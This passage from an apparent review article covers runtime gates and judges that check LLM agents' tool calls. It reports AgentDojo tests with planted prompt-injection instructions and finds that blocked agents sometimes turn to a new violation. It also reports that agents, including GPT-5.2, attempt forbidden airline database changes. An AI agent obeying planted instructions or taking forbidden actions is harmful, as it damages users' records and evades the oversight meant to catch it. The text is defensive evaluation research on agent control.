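Sah and colleagues don't report this sequence. Invented identifiers were common without any verifier, and the verifier isn't prompted to compare identifiers with real ones. Sah and colleagues do report that agents looped or stalled after nearly 85% of interventions, but stalling isn't a new violation. Dantas and colleagues also list "Enforcement reduces SSR" as one of the field's main claims, but the study's own results contradict it. They suggest that models make more mistakes after a refusal because the models saw few refusals in training, but they call this their own untested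 hypothesis.

A researcher has to run the same tasks with and without a gate to find out whether blocking causes new violations. Ray did this on AgentDojo, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent and planted instructions in the data it read. A judge scored each tool call before it ran, and the gate dropped the call if the score was too high. One gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a strict threshold, and the other used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a looser threshold. Each condition had 949 episodes.

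| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent did. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The looser gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance. Ray reports attacks and completed tasks separately, so the SSR is unknown.

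Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had sometimes worked, and compared each episode with its gated version. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the looser gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can divert an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of these cases may be variation between runs, because successful attacks without a gate also fell from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated the same episodes. Comparing two ungated runs would show how many differences to expect by chance.

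### Why ungated runs can mislead

It would be cheaper to record an agent without a gate, have the judge score its proposals, and calculate how many violations the gate would have stopped. A small mathematical model from Ray shows what can go wrong. The judge gives the agent's first proposal a high score 40% of the time and a low score 60% of the time. High-scoring proposals are violations in 80% of cases and low-scoring ones in 20%. Without a gate, the probability of a violation is

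0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%.

Blocking every high-scoring proposal would seem to remove the first term and leave a risk of 12%. But in this model, the agent makes a second proposal after a block. If the blocked proposal had a high score, the second one is a violation 60% of the time, although its own score is low. The gate lets it through, and the real risk is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%.

The recordings can't show the 60%, because the agent makes a second proposal only if a gate blocks the first. Ray proves that, in general, no calculation from ungated runs and scores alone can distinguish an agent that stops safely after a block from one that proposes a new violation. Without a gate, the two can behave identically and receive identical scores.

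To keep the risk at 5% in this model, a gate that stores the first score has to block an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per episode. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number has to block 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold has to block 1.14.

The judges' static scores also didn't predict how well they worked in the live runs. On AgentDojo's banking instructions, Gemma 2 9B had separated attacks from ordinary requests much better than the 3B judge (an AUC of 0.92 against 0.73). But as a live gate on the banking tasks, Gemma at its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144. The 3B judge reduced them to zero, but it blocked 91% of calls. The thresholds differed, so this doesn't show that the 3B judge is better.

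### Gates written in code

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates that don't use a language model. They used the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Before any call that changes the database, ordinary code reads the current records and applies four rules:

- The agent may cancel a reservation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flown flights allow it.
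- Changes to baggage must follow the policy on prices and allowances.
- The number of passengers can't change.
- The agent must have read a record before it changes it.

If a call breaks a rule, the gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. But calls go through unchecked if the gate's own code crashes.

| Model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
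| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Blocking can increase the SR here because the simulated airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including forbidden ones. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. If a customer isn't entitled to cancel, the correct final database still contains the reservation, and a gate that blocks the cancellation keeps it there. When the tools enforce the policy themselves, as in the benchmark's retail tasks, the gates add little.

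Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. GPT-4o mini's success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The cancellation rule accounted for almost all of the gain. All 161 of its blocks were correct, while another rule's blocks were correct only 5% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues selected the four rules using GPT-4o mini, and their repeat used new runs of the same 50 tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. They describe the GPT-5.2 result as only suggestive. Nobody has repeated it, and the true gain could be from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, so a stronger model still attempts forbidden changes. The benchmark grades only the final state, so these gains are in SR, not SSR.

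The tests of Soteria and Agent-C come closer to measuring how often strong models finish tasks safely, because they count only tasks completed without a violation. But the researchers who built each system also wrote the formal rules that defined a violation.

### The cost of checking

In the study by Sah and colleagues, the set-ups with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the one without, and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. For GPT-OSS on airline tasks, the average rose from 32,500 tokens per episode to 90,100 with the policy verifier. Tokens increased more than calls because the plans and verdicts lengthened the text the model processed in each call. At the high end, one in twenty of GLM's airline episodes used at least 355,000 tokens with the first verifier, compared with at least 129,000 without a verifier. These totals include the planning step, so the verifier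 alone would add fewer tokens.

For a firm that can use only compliant work, tokens per safe success may also be a better measure than tokens per episode. In GLM's airline runs, the set-up without a verifier used about 8.7 million tokens and had one safe success. The set-up with the policy verifier had seven and averaged about 2.8 million tokens for each. There were too few successes to show a reliable saving.

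Gates written in code add much less overhead. Reddy and colleagues' gates need no extra model calls, and AgentSpec's rules take milliseconds. Overhead rises when a language model must write a policy or plan for each task, as in Sapien and Soteria. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found that only AgentSpec's developers had quantified the overhead. None of the 38 studies in their review measured how much enforcement lengthens a whole task.

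### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medical research. In their version, each claim starts at High and drops one level (to Moderate, Low, then Very Low) for each of four problems: weak study methods, conflicting results, tests that differ from real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at Very Low, meaning that larger studies would probably produce very different figures. The claim about the verifier tax lost three levels because it rests on one study of one kind of task, with no confidence intervals for its main figures. The perfect conformance reported for Agent-C and AgentSpec and the early warnings from ProbGuard were also graded Very Low.

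The two claims graded Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that language models usually produce valid syntax when they translate English into temporal logic. Neither shows whether an agent can finish its work behind a gate. The grades are also generous by the usual GRADE standard, which starts observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues tell readers who prefer that standard to lower every grade by one level.

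There is no known independent replication of the figures from Sah and colleagues. On another benchmark with a similar pattern, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules, but that test had no gate to block the agent's actions.

One person selected the review's studies and didn't keep the individual screening records. Three of the review's authors later repeated the search and screened the 37 papers it returned, and all three agreed on 32. The new search found only 13 of the review's 38 studies, and all three judged three of those 13 to be outside the review's scope. They also found 11 eligible papers that the review had left out. Ten of these were already available at the time of the original search, including the papers on GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, two systems that check an agent's actions.
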